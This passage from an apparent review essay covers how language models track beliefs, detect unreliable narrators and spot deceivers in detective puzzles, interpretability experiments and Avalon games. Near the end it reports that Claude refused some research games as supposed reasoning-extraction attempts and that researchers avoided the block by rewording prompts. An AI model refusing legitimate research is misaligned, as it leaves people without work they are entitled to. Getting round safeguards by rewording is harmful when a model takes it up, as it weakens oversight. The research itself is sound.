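The models could surprise people about as well as the professionals, but not in a way that people found fair. Model-written stories averaged 0.127 on the human version of the fair-play score, better than the Holmes stories' 0.067, although readers thought the Holmes stories much fairer. The score's correlation with readers' fairness ratings was only 0.25. The score measures a lead over a naive reader, which seems to be only a small part of what people mean by fairness.

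The procedure may have made the task harder for the models than necessary. They wrote one paragraph at a time, and those that reason before writing could reread the story so far but not their earlier reasoning, including any plans for the story. A model that moved a chair in paragraph 6 might therefore have trouble explaining why in paragraph 25.

### Spotting a doubtful narrator

Brei and her colleagues tested whether models can recognise signs of an unreliable narrator. Their dataset, TUNA, has 817 first-person texts, of which 499 are excerpts from fiction. The rest are blog posts, hotel reviews and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Ten people with degrees in English literature, or studying for one, labelled each text for three kinds of unreliability:

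- **Within the narrator's own words.** The narrator hedges, digresses, sounds defensive or admits to a poor memory.
- **Between voices.** Another character contradicts the narrator, or the narrator describes having been unreliable in the past and shows no sign of having changed.
- **By resemblance to a type.** The narrator fits one of four stock figures, namely the naïf, the madman, the clown or the pícaro, a cunning rogue.

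The table shows the best average score for each kind across all models and training methods. The scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights every label equally.

| Kind of unreliability | Possible labels | Best score | Guessing, if all labels were equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own words | 2 | 63.9 | 50 |
| Between voices | 3 | 35.8 | about 33 |
| Resemblance to a type | 5 | 30.8 | 20 |

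Brei and her colleagues conclude that models find the more abstract kinds harder. The scores do fall, but partly because of the number of labels. The most striking result is for contradicting voices, where models do barely better than guessing. The labellers agreed fairly well on all three kinds before discussing their differences, so arbitrary labels alone don't explain the low scores.

The models tested were Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Phi-3, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence of what models can do now.

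A more lasting limitation is that TUNA leaves out narrators who set out to deceive. The hotel reviews come from a collection that includes fake reviews, but Brei and her colleagues used only the real ones. Sheppard would fit the dataset poorly anyway, because the labels describe how a narrator sounds, and skilled liars try to sound reliable. He writes calmly and precisely, and an excerpt from his visit to Ackroyd might well be labelled "reliable". An honest witness who says "I think it was about nine, but it was a long time ago" would count as unreliable under the first heading.

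### Naming the culprit

In *WHODUNIT*, Gupta (2025) gave models whole mysteries from Project Gutenberg, including *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, and asked them to name the culprit. GPT-4 Turbo was right 83.5% of the time, GPT-4o 82.7% and GPT-4o mini 74.1%.

These scores probably have little to do with detection. Gupta never mentions removing the revelation, so a model may only have had to find the page where the detective names the murderer. The list also includes *Crime and Punishment*, which shows Raskolnikov committing the murders. Gupta acknowledges that the stories and discussions of them were very likely in the models' training data.

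To reduce the effect of memory, Gupta also tested versions with different names. Some swapped names among the characters, and others used names from *Harry Potter*, Hollywood or Bollywood. The paper is inconsistent about the outcome. In the abstract, accuracy falls most with widely known names, but in the results section, it drops when the characters swap names and recovers when they get famous ones.

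Leelawat and Griffin (2026) report in *Watson & Holmes* that the drops were small either way, at 1 to 3%, and take them as a sign that the models had seen the originals. They add that it is uncertain whether new names remove the effect of memory. A model could recognise *Ackroyd* from the dictaphone and the helpful doctor, whatever the doctor is called. One would also expect a small drop if the models were simply reading the last chapter.

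Leelawat and Griffin also describe True Detective, an older set of online detective puzzles on which GPT-4 chose the right culprit only 38% of the time. Its puzzles run to about 1,200 words, while the median text in WHODUNIT is about 220 pages. A model of the same family did much better on these longer texts, which suggests that much of its success came from having the endings, either in the text or in its memory.

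Leelawat and Griffin's own benchmark deals with the memory problem better. They adapted a commercial board game, *Watson & Holmes*, whose cases are not sold or shared in digital form, so models are unlikely to have seen them. In a tutorial case, a man has died with foam around his mouth and a small puncture in his chest, and someone has recently bought strychnine and a medical kit. The question is exactly how he died. Strychnine is too bitter to swallow unnoticed, so the answer is that it was injected.

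The tests used 11 other cases with 37 questions in total. Players read an introduction and then visited about 15 locations per case in any order, each with its own page of clues. They answered all the questions after the introduction and again after every location. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 3, and it agreed with human graders almost as often as they agreed with one another. The overall score combines the score for the final answers with the average score over the course of the case, so solving a case early raises it.

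| Player | Average over the case | Final answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 1.81 | 2.46 | 2.14 |
| GPT-5 | 1.79 | 2.41 | 2.10 |
| Best of five people | 1.29 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.05 | 1.86 | 1.45 |
| Average of five people | 1.02 | 1.83 | 1.43 |

Leelawat and Griffin estimate that GPT-5 did better than 98% of people would, with a 95% confidence interval from 86% to 100%. Five computer science students are a small sample for that estimate, which also assumes that people's scores follow a bell curve. But GPT-5 outscored all five, who had an incentive to try hard because the best score on each case earned double pay. The models did worse relative to the students on longer cases, although the longest had only about 4,000 words.

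GPT-5 was already ahead after the introduction, when players had hardly any clues, possibly because it has learned how detective stories usually go. In the fair-play model's terms, it would be using knowledge from outside the story, as an experienced reader does. That is a good way to solve mysteries, but it could fail on a book like *Ackroyd*, which depends on breaking a convention.

*Watson & Holmes* doesn't test how well a model changes its mind, although the players answer the same questions repeatedly. Leelawat and Griffin gave the model a fresh prompt each time, with all the clues so far but none of its earlier answers. Only the students, who entered all their answers on one sheet, had to give up theories they had committed themselves to.

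### Asking before and after the revelation

None of these tests requires a reader to revise beliefs, as the last chapters of *Ackroyd* do. Someone can notice a doubtful tone in a narrator's voice without working out what happened, or name the murderer, from clues or from memory, without ever having trusted Sheppard. Revising a belief requires knowing what one believed before, identifying which parts depended on the narrator's word, and changing only those parts.

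Psychologists have a simple version of this test for children. In 1988, Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a sweet box that turned out to contain pencils, then asked what they had thought was inside before it was opened. Many three-year-olds could not report their earlier belief and answered "pencils".

A test for models could use short, unpublished stories told by a narrator like Sheppard. Here is one, told by Nora:

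1. On Thursday at six, Mr Hale locked the silver medal in its case and went upstairs to fetch his coat. He came down at ten past, and we left the museum together. I had nothing further to do there.
2. At seven, two neighbours saw Victor, the porter, climb over the garden wall with a parcel.
3. On Friday morning the case was empty. The lock had no scratches. There are two keys, Mr Hale's and the spare one that I look after.
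4. I told the police about the keys at once, and about Victor's debts.
5. On Saturday Victor showed them the parcel, a puppy he had been hiding from his landlady. Then they found the medal in my piano. I had taken it while Mr Hale was fetching his coat.

The model would see the first four parts, answer some questions, and only then see the last part:

| When | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
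| Before part 5 | How likely is it that each person took the medal? | Nora should be a serious suspect |
| Before part 5 | Where was the medal at ten past six? | The story doesn't say |
| After part 5 | Where was it at ten past six? | Nora had it |
| After part 5 | Did Victor climb over the wall with a parcel? | Yes, and he has explained it |
| After part 5 | Was anything Nora said in parts 1 to 4 untrue? | No, but she left out the theft |
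| After part 5 | Which sentence now means something different? | "I had nothing further to do there" |

A trusting reader would suspect Victor and believe the medal was in its case at ten past six. That reader could still do well on the later questions, and how much the answers changed would be the interesting result. The question about the wall checks that the model doesn't reject everything Nora reported, since the neighbours saw the climb and Victor has confirmed it.

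A model could do well by always suspecting whoever tells the story, so the test needs other versions:

| Change | What a good reader should do |
|---|---|
| Mr Hale sends Nora for his coat and stays by the case, and the police find the medal in Victor's room | Go on trusting Nora at the end |
| Mr Hale only pretends to lock the medal away, and Nora doesn't notice | Correct her mistake without calling her a liar |
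| The story omits the ten minutes and the keys, but still ends with Nora's guilt | Say that nothing earlier pointed to her |

The last version contains no clues pointing to Nora, so it tests for faux fair play. A model that explains how the clues led to her all along is inventing a justification for an ending it has already been given.

Sheppard suggests another version when he looks back on his account of the missing ten minutes and wonders whether a row of stars there would have made anyone suspicious. Researchers could put a row of stars in Nora's story after Mr Hale goes upstairs and see whether suspicion of her rises. If it rises sharply, the model can reason about the gap but did not detect it without the stars.

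Researchers could also measure the curse of knowledge. One group of readers would stop after part 4 and say whom they suspect. Another group would read the whole story and estimate the first group's answers. People who know the ending will probably overestimate how many suspected Nora. To test a model, researchers would use separate copies, so that the copy making the estimate had never given its own first impression. A model that estimates well would be imagining a reader who knows less than it does, as mystery writers have to.

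Researchers should also run the test both with and without the model's earlier answers in its context. If the model keeps saying Victor is guilty only when its earlier accusation is included, the error comes from staying consistent with that answer rather than failing to understand the revelation.

The questions should be concrete, because a model can detect a contradiction without its general judgements showing it. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) wrote or adapted 25 pairs of stories that differ in one passage, so that a later event fits one version and contradicts the other. In the title example, a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger. The contradictory event was less predictable to all the models they examined, so the models detected the contradiction in some way. But when the models rated the stories for coherence on a seven-point scale,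 four of the six gave the two versions average ratings less than a point apart. These were small or medium-sized open models, and stronger ones may do better. Asking "What did Mary eat, and why is that odd?" would still be a better test than asking for a rating.

Christie's Sheppard has some three hundred pages to earn the reader's trust, which short stories like Nora's can't match. Researchers could partly make up for this by having Nora tell several honest stories before the one about the medal, then comparing readers who have read those stories with readers who haven't.

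## What happens inside a model when it tracks beliefs

Unpublished stories and careful controls make it less likely that a model is only completing a familiar pattern, but researchers have to look at the model's internal computations to learn how it reached its answer.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, which later layers use. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to read information from activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study of two small models in which probes could separately read what the main character believed and what the reader knew. For Maxi's story, the probe for Maxi's belief would find "cupboard" and the probe for the reader's knowledge would find "drawer".

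But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. A stronger test is to change part of the computation and see whether the answer changes as predicted.

### Patching and blocking

Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers then run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one activation with the matching one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model outputs "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer. If it still outputs "Rome", the relevant information is somewhere else. Researchers can repeat this for different layers and tokens to find where the information is at each stage. The results depend on the prompt pairs they choose, as *Information Flow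 Routes* (2024) warns, and may not hold for other kinds of text.

Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and attention blocking cuts chosen connections between tokens. Researchers can stop a question's tokens from attending to one paragraph of the story, then measure how much less likely the model's answer becomes. A large drop means the answer depended on attention to that paragraph.

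### Beer, coffee and tea

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) gives the most detailed account of belief tracking. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

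They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In their account, it answers the question about Carla in four steps:

1. It labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla, the cup and the coffee together. It does the same for Bob's labels at the word "beer".
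3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their labels to find the matching set and retrieves the label "second drink".
4. It uses that label to find the word "coffee".

Prakash and his co-authors call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. A model processes a story before it reaches the question, so it makes sense to store information in a form it can look up later.

The best evidence for this is an experiment with a surprising result. Prakash and colleagues used a second story in which Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The question is the same, so the answer is "tea". They copied the activation at the very end of the second prompt into the same place in the first:

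| Layer of the copied activation | New answer to the first story | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | The activation stands for "the first drink" |
| After 56 | Tea | The activation already contains the word |

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both stories. It is hard to see why the model would output it unless the copied activation represented a position in the story rather than a particular drink.

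If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model should say that Bob believes the cup contains coffee. Prakash and his co-authors copied activations from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he could not. Patching the sentence about who sees whom changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink in layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer tokens did so only after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when both were patched together.

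They explain this with a third lookback. The model gives the sentence its own label, keeping one copy there and sending another to the question, and it can retrieve the information it needs only if the copies match. Blocking attention to earlier sentences suggested that the model retrieves Carla's label, which would give it access to what she knows when it answers for Bob, but the researchers call this speculation.

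An important limitation is that nobody in these stories believes anything false. The right answer is always either what the container really holds or "unknown", so the main experiments show how the model tracks who knows what, not how it separates a false belief from the facts. The team found similar patterns in BigToM, a benchmark that does include false beliefs, but could not repeat all the experiments there.

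They also studied only stories that the model had answered correctly, so their account explains success better than failure. They found the same mechanism in a larger Llama model and a smaller Qwen model. With three characters, all three models succeeded when no character could see the others, but none succeeded consistently when some characters could see others.

Labels based on position may also work badly in longer stories. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on lists of simple facts such as "Ann loves pie". In one small model given 20 such facts, position controlled the answer near the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. The models also used two other methods: searching for the fact that contained the word in the question, and following a direct pointer to the answer. A model would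 probably need all three methods to follow a story with as many characters and events as *Othello*.

### Whose version of the facts

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, July 2026) tests a model on false beliefs. The model reads: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It could store "blue" with a tag marking it as Anna's belief, or it could store both colours in the same way and select between them when it is asked a question.

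Their evidence favours the second explanation. They searched for a small part of the activation that controls which colour the model names. The part they found using questions about belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of its usual effect in three model families. So this part, which they call the value slot, holds a colour but doesn't determine whose version of the facts the model reports.

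That selection happens at the end of the question, in what they call the router. To test this, they copied a small part of the activation at that point from a text about a different object and colour, such as a belief that a hat is green. In every case, the model switched its answer from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was. It would have said "green" if the copying had transferred the colour. A matching experiment switched answers from belief to reality. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero.

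The study also shows why probes aren't enough to explain how a model reaches its answer. In one Qwen model, a probe at the colour word could perfectly distinguish a believed colour from a real one, but the part of the activation that controlled the answer did not depend on this distinction.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to run the experiments in *Mechanist* and found a similar separation in a much smaller model, Pythia-1B. In one example, James wrongly believes the World Cup final is in Los Angeles. Switching off a single attention head reduced accuracy on questions about such beliefs from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts stayed at 71%. Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%, but that perfect score may only mean the model was now repeating whatever the text said.

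A model can use the value slot even for beliefs that the story doesn't state. In another of Steele's tests, Carol sees one of two people paint a cup, and the model has to infer what colour she thinks it is. Changing whom she saw changed the answer in about 99% of cases. The model stores the inferred colour in largely the same slot as a stated belief, and Steele and his co-authors think a lookback puts it there.

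*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper by the same three researchers, reports that the router for beliefs also works for paintings, dreams, films and the past. A model may therefore handle "Anna believes the cup is blue" in much the same way as "In the painting, the cup is blue". That is enough to keep the believed or painted colour separate from the real one. The mechanism alone can't explain how a model follows a deception, because Anna, unlike a painting, can be lied to and can act on what she believes.

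### Does nested belief use the same machinery?

Steele, Wen and Han report early results on nested beliefs. In their example, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model has to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the value slot for ordinary beliefs also controlled the answers to these nested questions, with 90% of its usual effect. They conclude that the model reuses the same storage for nested beliefs.

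The example has a familiar flaw, because a model that ignores Anna and answers for Ben would also say "blue", and would naturally use the same slot to do so.

Their test of the router is better designed because it uses a deception story with three colours, so the nested answer differs from the first-order belief. In the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, the nested question had its own router, and neither router could replace the other. So nested belief seems to reuse the storage but not the selection. The storage and selection results each come from a single, different model, so the researchers treat both as preliminary.

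The same study also found that failing a test doesn't prove a model lacks the ability. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B got 9% of the nested-belief questions right, while the version trained to follow instructions got 94%. When the prompt included step-by-step guidance for the reasoning, the base version got them all right.

### When a model answers a shallower question

You et al. looked inside Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B to study the errors mentioned earlier, in which a model repeats the answer to a shorter version of the question. These made up 75% of Gemma's fourth-order errors on HOPTOM and 50% of Qwen3's. In the story of the letter, the model would answer "the desk" when the full question is about what Clara thinks.

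The 50% is weaker evidence than it looks because chance could produce a similar rate. A fourth-order question has three shorter versions. If a story mentions six places and the shorter versions all have different wrong answers, a model picking a wrong place at random would match one of them 60% of the time. Gemma's 75% is harder to explain by chance.

You's team then blocked attention from the question and answer to one paragraph at a time. They measured the effect in nats, a logarithmic unit. A drop of 12 nats means an answer is about 160,000 times less likely.

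| Answers examined | Hidden paragraph | Drop for Gemma | Drop for Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The one that settles the full question | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| Correct | All those that settle only shorter versions | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Wrong, repeating a shallower answer | The one that settles that shorter version | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| Wrong, repeating a shallower answer | The one that settles the full question | 0.01 | 0.13 |

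When the models answered incorrectly, the paragraph that the shallower belief was based on had the largest effect in 81% of Gemma's cases and 90% of Qwen3's. The researchers conclude that the models select evidence for the wrong perspective.

That is probably right, but part of the result is unsurprising. If a model answers "the desk", hiding the paragraph that mentions the desk should make that answer less likely, whatever led the model to choose it. The experiment shows that these errors come from a particular passage rather than a vague impression of the story, but it doesn't show why the model chose that passage.

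The small effects in the second row are also ambiguous. They could mean that the models reach correct answers without working through the intermediate beliefs. But the researchers hid the paragraphs only from the question and answer, so later parts of the story could still have carried information from them.

In a separate patching experiment, the researchers compared third-order questions that differed in one name. Information about that name mostly went straight to the end of the prompt rather than through the other names. This is some evidence against a model working through the chain one person at a time, though they say it doesn't rule out nested representations along the way.

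### How well the findings fit together

The three main studies agree that models retrieve much of the answer from the story when the question comes. Steele and his co-authors suggest that their router may be close to the pointer in Prakash's lookback, but they haven't tested this. Because You and her colleagues didn't look for labels or routers, their results fit both accounts but don't confirm either.

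Together, the studies suggest that models are good at storing who believes what but can retrieve the wrong item when a question has several layers. This would fit the earlier HOPTRACE results, in which choosing the right event mattered most. But this is still a guess, because the studies used different models and very different stories, and only You's team examined errors on deep questions.

All of these experiments need access to a model's internal workings, so they used models that anyone can download. The largest has 405 billion parameters, but most have between 1 and 70 billion. The models also answered without first writing out their reasoning. A model that writes out its reasoning can record intermediate beliefs as text and reread them, so it may depend less on the mechanisms described here.

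### What a liar intends

None of the three studies looks for a representation of why a character lied. The closest evidence is from *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026), which tried to recover people's beliefs, desires and intentions from the activations of two small models reading negotiations and attempts at persuasion. It recovered the intentions of the person being persuaded up to 91% of the time, but those of the persuader no more than 44%. The two sets of intentions may not have been equally hard to classify, and persuasion doesn't necessarily involve lying.

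*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) is about detecting a model's own deception, which is a different problem from tracking a character's. A model can represent Iago's intentions without intending to deceive anyone, so a detector for the model's own lies won't necessarily respond to his.

A direct test could use two versions of the letter story. In one, Anna lies to Ben that the letter is in the desk. In the other, she tells him the same thing but believes it, because she has misread a note. Ben ends up with the same false belief in both. Researchers could then copy activations from one version into the other. If this changed the model's explanation of why Anna said "the desk" but not its answer about where Ben will look, the model would represent Anna's intention separately from Ben's belief.

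Even when a model represents information internally, it might not use that information when it has to act. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers altered models' internal representations of an opponent's strategy or hidden cards during games, but this had only a weak effect on the moves the models chose.

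## Detecting manipulation as a participant

In the letter story, readers see Anna move the letter to the safe before she tells Ben it is in the desk. Ben, like Maxi's brother, hears only the claim and has to act on it without knowing whether it is true.

A story with an unreliable narrator comes closest to this, because the writer misleads the reader directly. But a reader loses nothing by trusting Dr Sheppard until the last chapter, whereas Ben may lose the letter before anyone explains what Anna was doing.

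### One order above the target

According to a common argument, a deceiver has to reason one order deeper than the target. If Ben thinks only about where the letter is, Anna has to think about what Ben will believe. To catch her, Ben has to ask what she wants him to believe, and why. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central question in detecting deception. Anna could then plan for a suspicious Ben, as a double bluffer does, and Ben would have to reason one order deeper again.

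Ştefan Sarkadi simulated this escalation in *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023). Some of his agents deceived and others investigated, with different levels of theory of mind, and evolutionary pressure determined which strategies dominated. Investigators had to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them, which produced a cycle that Sarkadi calls an arms race. The outcome also depended on population size and on whether agents learned from one another. The simulation shows that such a race can happen under certain rules, but not that people or language models are in one.

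A race towards more sophisticated theory of mind might also stop early. *Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) found that highly sophisticated agents could not fully exploit less sophisticated ones in competition, and that cooperation favoured lower levels of theory of mind.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) explains why a shallow reasoner is so vulnerable to manipulation. An agent that can only model others as simpler than itself has no correct model of an opponent who reasons more deeply, so it settles on a wrong one however carefully it weighs the evidence.

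Their example is a game of 12 rounds. In each round a sender offers the receiver a share of some money. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver assumes that the sender is one of a few simple types. Selfish senders start with offers near zero and raise them after a refusal, so refusing is worthwhile. Another type makes random offers, so refusing achieves nothing and the receiver should take whatever comes. A deceptive sender exploits this in three steps:

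1. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a selfish sender would hardly ever make.
2. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and stops refusing.
3. The sender cuts its offers sharply. The receiver goes on accepting, because a random sender could offer anything.

In the simulations, the sender kept on average 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected it to.

But a long run of low offers should look odd even to this receiver. Offers come in tenths, from nothing to the whole sum, and the chance that a random sender makes 11 offers in a row of a fifth or less is below one in a million. Alon and his co-authors therefore have the receiver check whether the sender's behaviour fits any type it knows. If it doesn't, the receiver stops relying on its theory of the sender and switches to a defensive policy meant to deter exploitation. This made the outcomes more equal, although the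 receiver never worked out what the sender was doing. Alon and his co-authors compare the receiver to ants that can notice that a disguised parasite in their colony is eating instead of working.

The one-order-above argument therefore applies to reconstructing a deceiver's plan. Noticing that something is wrong can take much less reasoning. For example, Ben might see thick dust on the desk drawer and doubt Anna without knowing what she is planning.

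### Looking for the traitors in Avalon

Saad and his co-authors wanted to train models to do the harder version, so they built a collection of games of Avalon. Their games have three good players and two evil ones. The evil players know who everyone is, while each good player knows only which side they themselves are on.

In each round, a leader proposes a team of two or three for a quest, and everyone votes on the team. The team members then secretly play a "pass" or "fail" card, and a single "fail" spoils the quest. Good players always play "pass", and evil players sometimes do the same to look innocent. The players then have a discussion. The first side to win three quests wins the game. One good player is the Investigator, who has to work out which two of the other four are evil.

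Language models wrote the collection's 250 games, which contain 1,000 rounds and 5,000 remarks. Each of the other players' 4,000 remarks is labelled with one of 37 tactics, such as "half-truths", "false consensus" or "honest mistake". The labels are arranged by how the speaker treats the truth and what the speaker wants from the others.

Outright lies are rare. Of the 1,610 remarks with tactics that only evil players can use, 122 (8%) fall in the category for assertions the speaker knows are false. Another 515 (32%) share true information for a bad purpose, and 906 (56%) mislead by omission or emphasis. A detector that only compared statements with the facts would miss most of the manipulation, just as it would miss Maxi's remark about the spoon. But GPT-5.2 chose most of the tactics, so the proportions are weak evidence of how people lie.

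After every round, the Investigator's notes record:

- two explanations of each player's behaviour, one assuming the player is good and one assuming the player is evil;
- a level of suspicion for each player, from minimal to extreme;
- what each player believes;
- for strong suspects only, a nested belief about how they expect to influence the others;
- what the Investigator says aloud, and whom the Investigator suspects.

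In one sample, a two-person quest fails, a good player accuses an evil one, and the evil one deflects. The Investigator strongly suspects the evil player and infers that this player is counting on the confusion to delay an accusation.

GPT-5.4 wrote the notes without knowing the roles. By the end of the game, it had identified exactly the right pair 93% of the time. This figure slightly overstates its accuracy, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose between two versions of the notes for each round. When both versions met all of Claude's criteria, which happened in 79% of cases, Claude could see the true roles when choosing.

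The quest results alone leave only one possible pair in 12 of the 250 games. In the others, guessing at random among the remaining pairs would be right about 29% of the time, compared with 93% for the notes. Saad and his co-authors attribute the difference to the dialogue. This probably overstates the dialogue's contribution, because random guessing treats every remaining pair as equally likely. A player who has been on three failed quests is more suspect than one who has been on one, and the votes and the leaders' choices of team may also help identify the pair.

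### Eighteen games out of 25

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 of the games. They first taught it to imitate the notes and then had it write its own, rewarding it for things such as naming the right suspects. The table shows the results on the 25 games they had held back.

| Detector | Games in which it named both evil players and nobody else |
|---|---|
| Best trained version of Qwen3-8B | 18 |
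| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 6 or 12, depending on the prompt |
| Guessing two players at random | About 4 |

Claude at first refused to continue 16 of the games, and Anthropic's system labelled these refusals as a response to attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. After the researchers changed phrases such as "reasoning trace" to "report", Claude answered every round.

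It is impressive that a model with 8 billion parameters did about as well as Claude, but it had a considerable advantage because the same models wrote its training games and its test games. It could learn those models' habits, including the clumsy giveaways that the researchers requested for less skilled liars. It was also the best of eight training runs, and the researchers ran that setup only once. With only 25 games, its two-game lead over GPT-5.6 Sol means very little.

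The results also don't show whether the nested beliefs helped, because every trained version learned to write them and there was none without them for comparison. The rewards depended on whether the notes contained beliefs about the appropriate players, but not on whether those beliefs were accurate. The model may have learned to recognise suspicious players and then written down a plausible motive.

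The Investigator isn't fully a participant either. A program set the quest results and votes in advance, and the other players don't respond to anything the Investigator says. The evil players adapt their tactics to their risk of exposure, but the Investigator can't question them or set a trap. Playing the Investigator is more like reading a story from one character's point of view, without a narrator's help and without consequences.

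Games between people were harder. Saad and his co-authors used 20 six-player games from an earlier study, with additional roles such as Merlin. The best detector's final verdict was right in 7 of them (35%), down from 72%, while the untrained model was right in 8 or 4, depending on the prompt. Training did not reliably improve the final verdict, but it did improve round-by-round judgments. A score that penalises both missed traitors and false accusations rose from 0.43–0.46 to 0.53–0.60. The researchers have not tested the detectors on deception outside Avalon.

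### False accusations

The improvement on the human games came mainly from naming more players. With one of the prompts, the untrained model named 1.17 players per round, of whom 63% were evil. After the better of two kinds of training with that prompt, it named 2.13, of whom 58% were evil. It caught more evil players but also accused about twice as many innocent ones, 0.89 per round, up from 0.44.

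In Avalon, a false accusation does little harm to an innocent player. The detector can also rely on two of the four candidates being evil. Outside the game, most people who tell someone the location of a letter do not intend to deceive anyone.

Over all rounds of the synthetic games, Claude Opus 5.5 named about 80% of the evil players and about 20% of the good ones. Suppose a detector with those rates read 1,000 messages, of which 10 were deceptive:

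| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10 | 990 |
| Messages it would flag | 8 | 198 |

About 96% of its accusations would be false. That figure isn't a forecast for Claude, which would presumably be slower to accuse people if it didn't know that two of them were guilty. But it shows why we can't assume that success in Avalon would carry over to an inbox.

The right level of suspicion also depends on the stakes. If believing a lie does ten times as much harm as doubting an honest person, doubt is the better choice once the chance of a lie exceeds 1 in 11. A request to transfer a company's savings is worth confirming by phone even when it is probably genuine, but an offer of a lift home usually isn't.

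A detector that looks for odd behaviour has a similar problem, because honest people also do odd things. Alon and his co-authors suggest that such a detector can become too sensitive, and that this may help explain suspicious or conspiratorial thinking even in people who don't reason in many layers.

### Predicting and acting

A target might also recognise a lie and still do what the liar wants. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. People usually assume the two go together. If Ben says "Anna wants me to search the desk" and then searches the desk, he has literal theory of mind but not functional. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this the knowing-doing gap.

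Riemer and his colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward a player misses by not playing as well as possible against this particular partner:

Δ = Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

Here *r*\*ₜ is the reward in round *t* from the best possible strategy, and *r*ₜ is the reward the player gets. A player can have low regret without forming an explicit theory of the partner.

The idea for the experiment came from a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent played rock 100 times in a row. The models soon predicted rock but went on choosing rock, paper and scissors about equally often. In the full experiment, each opponent always made the same move. A win added 1 point and a loss subtracted 1, so random play would have a regret of about 1 point per round.

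| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 |
| A simple program that learns from past rounds | 97.4% | 0.08 |
| A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 | 63.7% | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted its opponent's next move almost perfectly but made practically no use of the predictions. Llama 3 70B did better, but it was still slightly worse than the simple program even when the prompt included the opponent's next move.

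The model in the last row, which reasons before it answers, played about as well as the simple program but was much worse at predicting. The researchers asked for moves and predictions separately, so the model may have approached them differently. A test of predictions alone would have ranked it last. However, it did badly in rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reacted to its moves, with a regret of 0.91, and a deceiver is likely to react too.

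These are old models, and GPT-5 did well in the similar games described earlier. Newer evidence suggests that the gap has narrowed for the strongest models. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one player is a baker and the other a sailor, and the words are "flour", "anchor", "biscuit" and "day". If only the baker knows the other's profession, and both know this, the baker should choose "anchor", because the sailor can't be expected to think of flour.

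Most of the 14 models managed this only 20% to 30% of the time, often because the player who knew more didn't account for what the other didn't know. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always succeeded. When neither player knew the other's profession, the sensible choice was the unrelated word, and even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. Nobody lies in this game, but a target of manipulation who confuses private knowledge with shared knowledge will also have trouble spotting a liar who knows something she shouldn't.

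*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) includes deception. In a virtual room with two boxes, one agent knows which box contains money and has to guide or mislead another. The agents can move, look around, change their facial expressions and occasionally talk. The second agent ends up with whichever box it is nearest to after ten rounds.

Most of the models gave no clear signals. One with 14 billion parameters did, and when it was supposed to help, it moved and looked towards the right box. But its signals had almost no effect on the receiving agent, which ran on the same model. The receiver scored close to 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that receivers always follow the signals.

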